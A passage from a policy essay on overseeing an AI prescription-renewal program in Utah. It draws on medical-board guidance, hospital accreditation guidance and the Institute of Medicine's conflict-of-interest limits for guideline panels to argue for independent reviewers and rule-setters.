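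The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the agencies that license and discipline American physicians. In *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), it recommended holding physicians accountable for how they use AI, including when they follow its advice. It also said that physicians who depart from an AI's recommendation should be ready to explain why. This approach would make a careless reviewer answerable to a medical board, which is hard to reconcile with Utah's promise not to discipline a clinician who only supplies a name for Doctronic's prescriptions. But it applies to individual physicians and gives boards no power over a company that sets a reviewer's quota or chooses a more agreeable reviewer.

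The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internists, wrote to Utah's licensing board in June that agreement rates "do not, standing alone, establish that the tool is safe" for use without a physician. It asked for independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the program misses important problems, contributes to medication errors, or wrongly approves or refuses renewals. It urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until someone had independently validated the evidence.

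The College therefore wanted the research used to justify less review to be independent, but it did not ask the same of the daily review. Its letter never mentions that Doctronic's own physicians produced the agreement rates. That omission may have been deliberate, since most of the College's members who treat patients have employers too. But the College also warned of automation bias among clinicians, and it could have asked for independent reviewers on that ground, because a reviewer whose employer built the program has an extra reason to trust it.

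In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, the group behind the private assurance laboratories. The two organisations recommended that hospitals set up a structure for governing AI, ask vendors how they tested their tools, monitor the tools' performance once in use, and report safety problems confidentially to an outside body such as a patient safety organisation.

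This makes the hospital, whose staff the vendor does not pay, responsible for checking the vendor. Like the English system of two safety officers, it leaves a gap when a vendor sells directly to patients. The confidential reports would be easier to adapt. Utah could let Doctronic's physicians report near misses to a patient safety organisation without exposing their names or risking their jobs.

### Who may sit on a guideline panel

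Medicine has set numerical limits on conflicts of interest for the panels that write clinical guidelines. Their recommendations can affect millions of patients, and the specialists who know most about a disease often advise the companies that treat it. In *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), the Institute of Medicine recommended that:

- candidates declare their interests before anyone appoints them;
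- members sell investments that the guideline could affect, and leave marketing and advisory roles with companies it could affect;
- members with conflicts make up no more than a minority of the panel;
- neither the chair nor a co-chair have a conflict;
- funders have no role in developing the guideline.

The committee preferred panels with no conflicted members but accepted that some panels needed specialists who earn their living from the treatments under discussion. The limits let a panel use those specialists' knowledge without giving them control of the agenda or a majority of the votes.

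Justin Kung and colleagues (2012) compared 114 guidelines with the Institute of Medicine's standards. The median guideline met 8 of the 18 standards they checked. Among guidelines that disclosed interests, 71 percent of the chairs had a conflict. Most of the panels had finished their work before the standards were published, so these figures reflect earlier practice rather than defiance of the standards.

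Andrew Jefferson and Steven Pearson (2017) examined two influential American guidelines from after 2011. On the cholesterol panel, 44 percent of members disclosed commercial ties, which is within the limit. On the hepatitis C panel, 72 percent did, which is above it. The Institute cannot enforce its standards, so a medical society that ignores them can still publish its guideline.

The share of guideline panel members with conflicts of interest seems to depend heavily on the sponsor, although some organisations claim that they cannot find enough unconflicted experts. Jennifer Neuman and colleagues (2011) studied 288 members of guideline panels on diabetes and high cholesterol in the United States and Canada. They found conflicts among 16 percent of members when a government sponsored the guideline and 69 percent when another organisation did. Government panels may recruit more generalists,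 who receive fewer company payments but may also know less about the newest drugs.

How much these conflicts change the recommendations is less clear. Camilla Hansen Nejstgaard and colleagues (2020) pooled four studies and estimated that guidelines whose authors had ties to a drug or device company were 1.26 times as likely to favour its product. The plausible range was 0.93 to 1.69, so the true effect could be substantial or nonexistent. The Institute based its limits on the risk of influence, as its earlier committee had when defining a conflict of interest, and did not wait for proof of harm.

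Utah could apply the same limits to the people who set a prescribing program's rules, such as how recent a kidney test must be before the program renews lisinopril. Doctronic's medical advisors now help set those rules. A panel with a majority of outsiders and a chair with no conflict of interest could still include one or two of these advisors, who know the program best, but they would have to persuade colleagues the company does not pay.
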